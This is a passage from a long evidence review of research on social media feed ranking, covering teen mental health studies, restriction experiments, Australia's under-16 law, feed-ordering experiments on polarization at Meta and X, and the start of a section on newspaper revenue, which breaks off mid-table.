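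Ferguson (2026), in *Screen Time and How Weak Meta-Studies Misinform Us*, argues that correlations below 0.10 are almost always noise. A girl who fills in two questionnaires on a bad day may exaggerate both how low she feels and how much time she spends on social media, and the answers will then correlate even if neither causes the other. One of Teague and colleagues' own results gives this some support. The link with depression was weaker when a clinician or researcher assessed the depression than when the teenager reported it, and the difference was about as large as the average correlation itself. But they had few studies for that comparison, and the link with depression remained when they kept only the studies they rated good.

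A more important limitation is that only about a fifth of the review's estimates accounted for how the children were doing at the start. Orben raises this in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*. Children who are already struggling may turn to social media, and some personalities or family circumstances may lead to both heavy use and low mood. She added that the review strengthens both the claim that there might be harm and the case for protecting children, so it would be unfair to group her with those who see nothing to worry about.

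The link with depression also weakens with longer follow-up, from 0.12 in studies that checked again within a year to 0.04 after one to three years and 0.03 after more than three. If social media gradually made teenagers more depressed, the link should hold steady or grow. This pattern looks more like a passing effect, or like heavy use and low mood occurring together.

Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms*, accounted for stable differences between children by comparing each child with themselves over time. They surveyed 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester once a year for three years, starting when the pupils were about 12 and a half. They tested whether pupils who used social media more than was usual for them had more emotional difficulties than was usual for them a year later. According to Platformer, the study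 found no such increase in girls or boys.

By contrast, a smaller study in Melbourne suggests that social media does harm. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 young people and compared those who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one. A year later, the heavier users had about 6 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 people. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13.

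The Melbourne researchers compared teenagers with each other, after adjusting for the differences they had measured. If a difference they hadn't measured, such as quarrelling parents, led to both heavy use and depression, it would produce a link in Melbourne and none in Manchester. That favours the sceptics. But the Manchester method, which compares each teenager with their own usual level, can miss harm. If a girl started using Instagram heavily at 11 and has been a little gloomier ever since, her usual level already includes the harm, so the method can't detect it. A survey taken each autumn also couldn't detect unhappiness that was confined to the spring.

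Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports on a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents, in which addiction-like social media use and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls. The study found no such cycle for anxiety. *Navigating the adolescent digital playground* reports a weaker link between social media and symptoms such as anxiety and depression among adolescents with better self-control.

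Compulsive use is much closer than total hours to the hazard the engineer of 2009 wrote down, which was a feed that keeps young users on it longer than they intended. It is also harder to measure cleanly, because a questionnaire about feeling unable to stop partly measures how bad the person feels in general.

### Giving it up for a fortnight

Experiments avoid the question of which came first, because they assign people at random to cut down on social media. Burnell, Meter and Andrade pooled 32 of them in *The effects of social media restriction* (2025). A review by Lopes and colleagues, some of whom belong to the same research group as Haidt and Rausch, covers 35. A draft with the same number of experiments and participants appeared as *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, and the newer figures come from a September 2026 essay in Haidt's newsletter, After Babel. The table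 gives the average improvement in standard deviations, with the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) in brackets.

| Review | People | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 5,544 | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.32) | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.43) |
| Lopes and colleagues, draft | 7,160 | 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32) | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.34) |
| Lopes and colleagues, newer figures | 7,160 | 0.21 (0.11 to 0.30) | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.39) |

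The figures for depression are all close to 0.2. This means that if you picked at random one person who had cut down on social media and one who hadn't, the one who had cut down would have milder symptoms about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. These averages depend on the analyst's choices. The figure for anxiety, for example, moved from 0.19 to 0.27 between two versions of what appears to be the same review.

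People who agree on the effect sizes still disagree about how to describe them. Burnell and colleagues concluded that their results gave "only weak support" for restricting social media. After Babel responds to such remarks by pointing out that school programmes to prevent depression have an average effect of 0.21, and that exercise and psychotherapy for young people each average 0.29, although all three require far more staff and money than deleting an app.

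The comparison with therapy is a good one, but it makes the experiments look better than they should in one respect. Therapy is supposed to leave patients better able to cope after it ends, while a break from Instagram may help only as long as it lasts. Most of these experiments lasted one to three weeks.

The length of the break explains some of the disagreement between reviews. In 2024 Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.09, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. Haidt and Rausch report that when researchers split the same experiments by length, people felt worse after breaks of less than a week (by 0.175) and better after longer ones (by 0.156). In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed Ferguson's set and also found a benefit from breaks of about a week or more.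 Heavy users may go through something like withdrawal at first. However, PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes another review, led by Laura Lemahieu, in which giving up social media entirely had no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction.

A bigger problem is the participants' age. Monika Neff Lind, Stephen Schueller and Odgers gathered 40 randomized experiments on cutting back on social media and found that none included anyone under 16, according to ScienceBlog's *Governments Are Banning Teens from Social Media Without Any Evidence*. The average age was 23 in the experiments that Burnell and colleagues pooled. Researchers have run these trials mostly on students because they are easy to recruit, and have then applied the results to 13-year-olds.

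It is unclear whether younger teenagers would gain more or less from stopping social media use. The risks in Melbourne were greatest at 12 and 13, which suggests they would gain more, but the benefits in the experiments tended to increase with age, which suggests they would gain less.

Of the 40 experiments, eight found no effect and eight found that people felt worse in some way, such as lonelier. Haidt and Rausch count only the 16 of Burnell's experiments that measured depression clearly, and 14 of those found a reduction in depression. Both counts can be right, because someone may feel less depressed but lonelier in the same week.

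Participants in these experiments, like those in Meta's Project Mercury, may have felt better because they expected to. If half of the improvement comes from that expectation, the real effect on depression is closer to 0.1. The experiments are still the best evidence that social media harms some young adults, because expectations are unlikely to explain the whole effect, especially among people who felt worse in the first few days.

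A trial planned in Bradford, in the north of England, may help answer the question of age. Orben is one of the trial's leaders, and Wellcome, a British research charity, is funding it. Researchers there have already surveyed 8,466 pupils aged 12 to 15 for *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, and used the answers to estimate what various daily limits on social media might achieve. Those estimates assume that the link between social media use and mental health is causal, which the trial would test.

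### When a whole campus or country changes

In the experiments above, one person cuts down on social media while her friends carry on as before. Researchers call the result a local effect. The global effect, from changing everyone's use at once, could be quite different. A student who quits Instagram on her own may miss her friends' plans, but if they all quit, they will have to make plans some other way.

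The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most other people on campus would give up the same platform too, the students would, on average, have paid for that to happen. The study recorded students' preferences and did not measure their moods, but the results are a good reason to think that experiments on individuals could underestimate the harm.

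The best evidence on a global effect comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one group of American colleges after another between 2004 and 2006. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' answers to a regular health survey before and after Facebook arrived, using colleges that didn't yet have it to account for other changes. Symptoms of poor mental health rose by about 0.085 standard deviations, and the economists suspected that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

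Facebook started with the most selective colleges, so the order in which colleges joined wasn't random. But the method compares changes over time, so a constant difference between colleges, such as Harvard's students always being more depressed than others, wouldn't affect the result. The result would be misleading only if something else began to depress students at each college just as Facebook arrived there. That is possible, but it is hard to think of what it could be.

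Haidt and Rausch also cite several studies of broadband, which reached some districts before others. Young people's mental health worsened after broadband came to parts of Germany, Italy, Spain, England and the United States, especially among girls and young women. One American study covering 2000 to 2008 found an improvement, which the researchers attributed to a better local economy. These studies cover whole populations for years, but broadband also brought games, pornography and online shopping, so they are weaker evidence about social media than the Facebook study.

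Since December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 436 adolescents just before the law took effect and 408 of them again about three months later. At the follow-up, more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. The most common age check they had encountered was a request to state their age.

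Among 14- and 15-year-olds, the share using social media every day fell from 78 to 69 per cent, while among those aged 16 and over it rose from 80 to 89, which looks like a sizeable effect. Barnes and colleagues based their main test on adolescents close to their 16th birthday, who should differ in little except whether the law covers them, but they had only 49 just below the line and 38 just above it. The estimated difference in daily use was 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, so the test rules out almost no effect size. They had planned the study to detect a difference of 45 points, and the law evidently had a smaller effect than that. They didn't report on mental health, and a 12-month follow-up is due in December 2026.

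The Australian government's evaluation is larger. Stanford's Social Media Lab is following more than 4,000 children aged 10 to 15, along with a parent of each, and published its first results in July 2026. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* reports that after three months the share of children with accounts had clearly dropped, to 42 per cent, but their use of the platforms had hardly fallen. Their offline activities and psychological well-being hadn't changed.

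Supporters and opponents of age limits have both read too much into these results. If children go on using social media as before, we can't learn from their mood what would happen if they stopped. The results are still evidence against the law as it was enforced in its first three months. Other governments are copying the law. The British government, which set up its own pilots in 2026, announced in June that it would stop platforms from serving under-16s.

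### Does it explain the decline since 2012?

Young people's mental health seems to have got worse. Haidt and Rausch report that, of 47 countries and territories that surveyed 15-year-olds in both 2015 and 2018, 40 recorded a clear fall in life satisfaction and only South Korea recorded a clear rise. Cotton and Gleeson note that the share of Australians aged 16 to 24 with a mental disorder rose from 26 per cent in 2007 to 39 per cent in 2022. Smartphones and social media spread over the same period, but there were other changes too, including a greater willingness to talk about mental illness.

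Haidt and Rausch use a calculation to estimate what the experimental results would mean for a whole population. Their well-being scale has an average of about 51 and a standard deviation of about 7, and a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If the scores follow a bell curve, 7.7 per cent of people fall below 41. If everybody's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the average effect on well-being in Burnell's review, only 5.0 per cent would, so this small shift in the average would cut probable depression by about a third.

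The arithmetic is right, and it explains why an effect that looks trivial for one person can matter for a country. But it assumes that every young person would gain as much as the volunteers in the experiments did, and that the gain would last. In a more cautious estimate reported by After Babel, Lopes and colleagues calculated that ending all intense and problematic use by adolescents would eliminate 17.5 per cent of cases of depressive symptoms, and ending half of it would eliminate 8.7 per cent.

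If, very roughly, 17.5 per cent of the Australian cases in 2022 were also due to social media, that would account for about 7 percentage points of the 13-point rise in disorders, or about half. This estimate is generous in that it treats the whole effect in the experiments as real and applies a figure for depressive symptoms to disorders of every kind. But it leaves out any global effect, which would raise it. Social media's share of the decline could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half.

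The US National Academies concluded that published research didn't support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level (cited in Mansfield et al., 2025). The claim seems unproven, though it hasn't been shown to be false.

The most recent US figures complicate the case that social media harms adolescents' mental health. In the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8 per cent in 2021 to 15.4 per cent in 2024, while teenagers kept using social media. Haidt and Rausch report that American teenagers now spend nearly five hours a day on it, and that more of that time than before goes on TikTok and other feeds that depend heavily on ranking.

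The rate was about 9 per cent in 2012, although the survey has changed its methods since then. The pandemic probably explains much of the peak in 2021, so the later fall doesn't show that social media is harmless. But anyone who attributes the whole rise to feeds has to explain why distress fell while the feeds got better at holding attention.

### Would a different order have helped?

Almost all of this research measures how long teenagers spend on social media or whether they have it at all. Neither Project Mercury nor an experiment in which people give up Instagram for two weeks can separate the effect of ranking from the effects of friends' photos, private messages, like counts and the habit of picking up the phone.

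The Facebook study counts slightly against ranking as the reason for the harm. Facebook had already reached the colleges when it introduced News Feed in September 2006. Until then, students who wanted to compare their lives with their friends' had to look up profiles one at a time. If their mental health suffered anyway, a social network can do harm without an algorithm choosing what users see, although a ranked feed might well have made the harm worse.

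Teague and colleagues compared the years before and after 2012 and found that social media use was more strongly linked in the later period only to drinking, smoking and drug use. Cotton and Gleeson's review found no stronger link with anxiety or depression in recent years. If ranking were the main cause, one might have expected the link with poor mental health to strengthen, because Instagram and Twitter began ranking their feeds in 2016 and TikTok became popular later.

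That argument has a gap. Ranking could harm teenagers by making each hour of use more harmful or by increasing the number of hours. Both reviews look at how symptoms vary with use, so they could have detected only the first effect. If each hour does as much harm as it did in 2010 but ranking has doubled the hours, the link between an hour of use and symptoms would look unchanged even though the total harm had doubled.

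The regret young people say they feel about platforms doesn't closely match how much those platforms rely on ranking either. In a survey of Americans aged 18 to 27 that Haidt and Rausch ran with the Harris Poll, 47 per cent wished that TikTok had never existed, and 43 per cent wished the same of Snapchat, where friends mostly send each other pictures and messages. The figure was only 15 per cent for YouTube, which has ranked videos by expected watch time since 2012, and that was lower than for messaging apps. Some of the worst things that happen to teenagers online, such as blackmail over sexual images, usually start with a message from a stranger, and a company could do a lot about those without changing the order of the feed.

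Australia's law has created a rough test of one part of ranking, personalization. A 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without an account, but Education Next points out that YouTube can't personalize the feed. So if many children lost their accounts and kept watching, they used social media about as much as before with less personalized ranking, and after three months they felt no better. This is weak evidence, because some of the children had moved to fake or borrowed accounts, software still chooses the order of a feed without personal data, and there was no comparison group. But it's one of the few cases where ranking changed much more than use did.

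The strongest argument for blaming ranking is that it may seriously harm a minority of teenagers without much changing the average. Suppose a girl who is worried about her weight stops for a few seconds at a video about fasting. The ranker records the pause and shows her another, and within a week her feed is full of them. A classmate who pauses at videos of horses gets more of those instead. Platformer objects to studies of total hours because they don't distinguish between watching dances and watching posts that encourage anorexia. Instagram's researchers had the same worry about the Explore page. If one girl in 50 gets such a feed and her symptoms rise by one standard deviation, the average for all girls rises by 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for a study of a few hundred to detect.

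An experiment could settle much of this. With teenagers' and their parents' consent, a company would give half the teenagers the usual ranked feed and half a chronological one, without telling them which. Both groups would keep the same app, friends and phone. After a few months, researchers would ask how they were sleeping and feeling. If the company also capped both groups' time on the app in some schools but not others, researchers could tell whether ranking does harm by lengthening visits or by what it selects. Giving whole schools the chronological feed would show whether it matters that a teenager's friends have it too.

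Hardly anyone seems to have published an experiment that changes the ranking of teenagers' feeds and then measures their mental health. The closest is still Facebook's 2012 experiment, which hid some posts from people's feeds for a week and measured the words they wrote, but it didn't focus on teenagers.

Much of the difficulty is that small effects take large samples to detect. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, an experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. An effect of 0.2, the size found in the experiments on giving up social media, requires 400 people per group, which a university can recruit. An effect of 0.05 requires 6,400, and an effect of 0.02, as in Facebook's 2012 experiment, requires 40,000. Only a platform has that many teenage users and controls what they see.

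Meta's settlement with the states obliges it to offer teenagers a feed without personalized ranking, but those who choose it will differ from those who don't, perhaps because they are already worried about their social media use. Comparing the two groups would again leave it unclear whether the feed affected teenagers' mental health or their mental health affected their choice of feed. Meta could avoid this problem by making the unranked feed the default for a random half of the teenagers who agree to share their data with the new research foundation.

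## Does feed ranking increase political polarization?

Since 2020, researchers studying politics have repeatedly changed the order of people's feeds on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, so the evidence on the effects of ranking itself is much better for polarization than for teenagers' mental health.

Most of these experiments are about affective polarization, which researchers usually measure with a "feeling thermometer". People rate their own party and the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and the researchers subtract the second rating from the first. Someone who gives her own party 75 degrees and the other 30 has a gap of 45.

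According to a summary by the blogger tecunningham (2023), the economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that the average gap in the United States grew from about 25 degrees in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, almost entirely because people felt colder toward the other party. The rise equals 1.08 standard deviations (SD) of the 1978 scores, so one SD is about 23 degrees.

Researchers use different versions of the measure. Some ask only about the other party, while others also ask how comfortable people would be with a friend who supports it. The gap can also narrow because people like their own party less, which is probably not the change that someone worried about political hatred wants. None of these versions measures disagreement over policy, which can grow, over immigration for example, without people liking each other any less.

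### Do hostile posts get more engagement?

Ranking could polarize people in three steps. Posts that attack the other side draw a lot of engagement, so the ranker shows more of them, and readers who repeatedly see these attacks come to dislike the targets. This explanation requires all three steps to occur.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies in which moralizing, toxic or hostile posts drew more engagement than other posts. One of them, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, was a field experiment, so there is evidence that toxicity increases engagement as well as correlating with it. Facebook's scientists had found something similar about posts that drew angry reactions.

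Evidence from X points the other way. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recorded what 1,256 American users saw and did in the summer of 2024. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. About a third of the political posts were hostile by the researchers' definition. If these engagement patterns are typical, X's ranker could still spread hostility by promoting political posts in general, but engagement would not lead it to rank hostile political posts above moderate ones.

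### What Twitter's ranking amplified

A hostile tweet may appear near the top of someone's feed because of the ranking or because that person follows hostile accounts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a test designed to separate these causes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The participants then judged all the tweets in random order.

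The ranked tweets expressed more hostility toward political opponents than the recent ones did, by 0.24 standard deviations, and more anger, by 0.47. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Reading the ranked tweets also made people feel worse about the other side, by 0.17, and very slightly better about their own.

Participants liked the ranked tweets a little more overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones, so Twitter wasn't just giving people the politics they wanted. This is close to the hazard the 2009 engineer wrote down, in which attacks on opponents reach more people than posts readers value just as much.

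A company might try to fix this by ranking posts according to what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by picking the ten tweets that each participant had rated highest. It contained less hostility, almost entirely because attacks on the participant's own side had gone, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The simulation chose from only about 20 tweets per person, and a platform with thousands might find some civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. Still, the result suggests that asking users what they like, as Facebook does, could leave them with feeds whose hostility is aimed mainly at the other side.

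Participants reported their feelings straight after each tweet, so these results don't show whether the dislike lasted. To find that out, researchers have to change people's feeds and measure their feelings later.

### Four experiments during the 2020 election

Academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting American users from September 24 to December 23, 2020, a period that included the presidential election. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over what they published.

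In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political posts, but their polarization didn't measurably change. In another experiment, the team removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. That didn't change political attitudes either, though it slightly reduced participants' knowledge of the news.

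Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the idea of the filter bubble more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For half of 23,377 Facebook users, they lowered the feed ranking of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The share of what people saw that came from these sources fell from 54 to 36 per cent. Affective polarization, extremity of opinion and six other attitude measures stayed about the same.

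The researchers also had data on every active adult user in the United States. The median user saw about half of her posts from like-minded sources and 15 per cent from sources on the other side. Only one user in five saw more than three quarters from like-minded sources. These figures count against Pariser's and Sunstein's theories, but the experiment doesn't rule out that ranking spreads hostility, because it barely changed how much hostility people saw. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of the feed, a drop of little more than one post a day.

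The project's newest experiment has a similar weakness. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation by about 70 per cent, and found no effect on attitudes even among people who had been seeing a lot of them. Misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that on Facebook this meant removing about three posts out of 250 a day.

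### Meta's emergency measures

In the chronological-feed experiment, the ranked feed contained 40.9 per cent less material from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed. Readers could easily take this to mean that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the ranked feed wasn't the normal one, because Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate set of Facebook data, the researchers calculated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent after election day. A good part of the difference between the two feeds may therefore have come from measures that Meta later withdrew.

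*Science*, which had published the experiment, also published a reply letter from Guess and colleagues, who had already cautioned in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta maintained that it had been open about the changes. But according to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that the researchers hadn't discussed the changes much.

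The objection is strong for exposure to misinformation but weaker as an explanation for why attitudes didn't change. If removing 70 per cent of posts from untrustworthy sources made no difference to polarization, a drop of 24 per cent is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. However, nobody outside Meta knows exactly what most of the 63 changes did, and some may have reduced other kinds of divisive post. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean ranked one, so it can't show how the ordinary feed of 2019 affected people.

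### Changing the amount of hostility

Piccardi and colleagues could run their experiment without X's permission because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including contempt for the other party's supporters, opposition to cooperation between the parties and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile.

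The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension changed nothing for the first three. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds and added more of them to another's. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds it left alone.

Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The true effects could therefore be negligible or about twice as large as the estimates. Three quarters of the participants hadn't noticed any effect on their feeds, so it's unlikely that they were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

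The two effects were about the same size, which is odd because one group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts while the other saw only 23 per cent more. The added posts all took the reader's own side, which may have given them a stronger effect, or the similarity may be due to chance.

This matters for judging X's own ranking. Suppose it shows people a quarter more hostile posts than they would otherwise see. If the effect is proportional to the number of posts, the first group's result implies that removing the extra posts would warm people's feelings by about half a degree, while the second group's implies that adding them cooled those feelings by more than two degrees.

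Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects they measured to about three years of growth in American polarization. The comparison helps show how large the effects were, but the national rise has lasted for decades, and they surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, too soon to show whether the effects would last. Participants who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness while reading, but those differences were no longer significant in the final survey.

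Stray and colleagues ran a longer and larger experiment, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. Their extension worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Some participants kept their usual feeds, and the others got one of five new rankings, which:

- moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- did the same, and also moved down insults and moral outrage
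- replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value
- added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

Across all five rankings together, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, as people felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. Two rankings had a significant effect on their own: the one that moved insults down (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044).

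The researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes, so one result that just passes the usual statistical threshold isn't very convincing. It is more convincing because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and because Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect with a different method. A real change to the feed might also have a larger effect, since the extension worked only on computers and most people read their feeds on phones.

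Participants spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 20 seconds a day more on X, which gives little reason to think a less divisive feed would seriously hurt a company's business. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially people whose feeds gained news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Their support for political violence and their empathy for the other side didn't measurably change.

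These two experiments are the best evidence that a feed can affect how people feel about the other party. They don't show that ranking by engagement has made those feelings worse, because neither compared a company's ranking with an unranked feed.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Until recently, experimenters had mostly taken ranked feeds away from people who already used them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also gave a ranked feed to people who had not been using one. In 2023 X let its users choose between "For you", a ranked feed that includes posts from accounts they don't follow, and "Following", which shows posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order. Of the 4,965 Americans who completed the experiment, 76 per cent had been using the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one.

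The researchers assigned each person at random to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. This created four groups: people who kept the chronological feed, people who kept the ranked feed, people who had the algorithm turned on, and people who had it turned off. The table shows some of the outcomes at the end, as percentages of each group.

| | Chronological throughout | Algorithm turned on | Ranked throughout | Algorithm turned off |
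|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Turning the algorithm on moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Turning it off moved the same index by 0.02, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, because about 3,800 people took part in the comparison for turning the algorithm off and only about 1,200 in the one for turning it on.

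Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people followed. Among the first 100 posts in each kind of feed, the ranked feed contained about 20 per cent more conservative posts but only 3 per cent more liberal ones. It also contained 27 per cent more posts from political activists. People who had the algorithm turned on started following some of these accounts, mainly those of conservative activists.

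A man who has always used the chronological feed might switch to the ranked feed, see a post he likes by an activist he has never heard of, and follow her. If he switches back, he will still see her posts, because the chronological feed shows everyone he follows. A woman who has used the ranked feed for five years probably followed the same activist long ago. Turning the algorithm off changes the order of her feed but leaves the activist in it, so there is little reason for her opinions to change back.

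The researchers tested this by checking participants' chronological feeds at the end, including those of people who weren't using them. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed for the seven weeks had about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who didn't switch. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one made no significant difference. Only 599 people supplied this data at the end, so the exact figure is uncertain.

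The table also fits this explanation. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, people's views of Zelensky almost exactly matched those of people who had used it all along. But users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more often graduates than those on the ranked feed, and they used X more. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but people who choose their own feed may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't capture.

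Neither change altered affective polarization. The researchers combined it with party loyalty in one measure, which moved by 0.004 standard deviations when they turned the algorithm on and by 0.002 when they turned it off. So people's opinions shifted without any sign that they disliked the other party more. The shift seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly moving. This could push the two parties' supporters further apart on policy, which is also a kind of polarization.

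The asymmetry is a good reason to doubt that the 2020 experiments proved ranking harmless, because Meta's users had been on ranked feeds for years and the researchers could only turn the ranking off. But the result does not support the claim that ranking makes people hate their political opponents, since turning X's algorithm on did not do that either, at least within seven weeks.

The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023, about nine months after Elon Musk bought it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm promotes the most engaging political posts, which in this case happened to be conservative. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured the right in 2016. On another platform or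 in another country, a similar algorithm might push people to the left.

### Polarization before the feeds

The American gap grew by about 25 degrees in the 42 years from 1978 to 2020, or 0.6 degrees a year. Facebook introduced its feed in 2006, 28 years into that period. If the growth was steady, about 17 of the 25 degrees came before any social media feed existed to contribute, so feeds could have contributed only to the remaining 8 or so.

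Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that between 1996 and 2012, polarization among Americans increased most in the groups least likely to use the internet and social media, especially older people. If feeds were the main cause, one would expect the largest increase in the groups most likely to use social media.

That evidence is strong for the years it covers, but it ends before Twitter and Instagram ranked their feeds and before Facebook's 2018 ranking change. It also can't rule out indirect effects. The Polish party that blamed Facebook's ranking for its increasingly negative posts may well have taken the same tone into its television interviews, where people without a Facebook account would hear it. Journalists and politicians use X heavily, and what they read there reaches their audiences.

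In the economists' comparison of about a dozen countries, affective polarization rose in some and fell in others over the four decades, with no clear connection to internet use. This is harder for critics of social media to explain, because people in all these countries could use much the same platforms. A critic could reply that ranking only amplifies existing divisions, and so does more damage in a country with two hostile parties. This is plausible, but it makes American politics a large part of the cause.

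Political polarization in the United States has other possible causes. The blogger tecunningham lists the political realignment of the South, changes to how parties choose their candidates, talk radio and cable television. One study the blogger cites estimates that cable news could explain an increase in polarization as large as the one between 2000 and 2008.

### How much could ranking have added?

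The experiments with Meta found effects on affective polarization of less than 0.03 standard deviations, or roughly one degree. tecunningham argues that this is compatible with a large effect on the whole country, because the experiments measured only local effects, and only after a few weeks. Allowing for this and several other differences, tecunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment would measure.

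If the true effect in the experiments were 0.03, the total would be 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or about 7 to 14 degrees, which could account for all 8 degrees of growth since 2006. But the Meta experiments are also consistent with a true effect of zero, so ranking could be responsible for anything from none of the recent growth to all of it. The multiplier is also only a guess, and it assumes that small effects build up over the years, although the effects of political messages often fade.

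Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether change more of their lives, but they also measure local effects and don't settle the question either. Paying Americans to give up Facebook for a month in 2018 reduced one broad index of polarization by 0.16 standard deviations. But tecunningham notes that much of the reduction came from a question about what news people had seen, and that neither measure of affective polarization changed significantly. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports that leaving Facebook in France had almost no effect on any kind of polarization.

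Feed ranking didn't start American polarization, and filter bubbles are a poor explanation for it. Giving everyone a chronological feed probably wouldn't undo it quickly. But the contents of a feed do make a difference. When researchers changed them, people's feelings changed too, though only by a degree or two.

Nobody has yet shown that ranking a feed by engagement makes people dislike the other party more than an unranked feed would. Critics can still fairly say that Twitter's ranking promoted angry political posts that its users didn't especially want, that X's ranking later changed some users' opinions in a way that switching it off didn't reverse, and that companies could reduce hostility a little without giving up much.

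## How much did feed ranking change the economics of news?

American newspapers lost about four fifths of their advertising revenue between 2005 and 2022. The loss is undisputed, but people disagree about how much of it social media caused, and how much of that share had to do with how feeds ranked posts.

A feed can cost a newspaper money in two ways. Advertisers can move their budgets from the paper to Facebook, regardless of how it ranks posts. Facebook can also send fewer readers to the newspaper's website after its engineers change the ranking. Visits through links on other services, which publishers call referral traffic, depend heavily on the order of the feed.

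### Most of the money left early

The Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (Barthel, 2023) gives the newspaper industry's revenue up to 2022, when the series ended. The table shows some of the years, in billions of dollars. The online column is a rough estimate, made by multiplying all advertising revenue by the share that publicly traded newspaper companies earned online.

| Year | All advertising | Online advertising | Sales to readers |
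|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 49.4 | no figure | 10.7 |
| 2009 | 27.6 | no figure | 10.1 |
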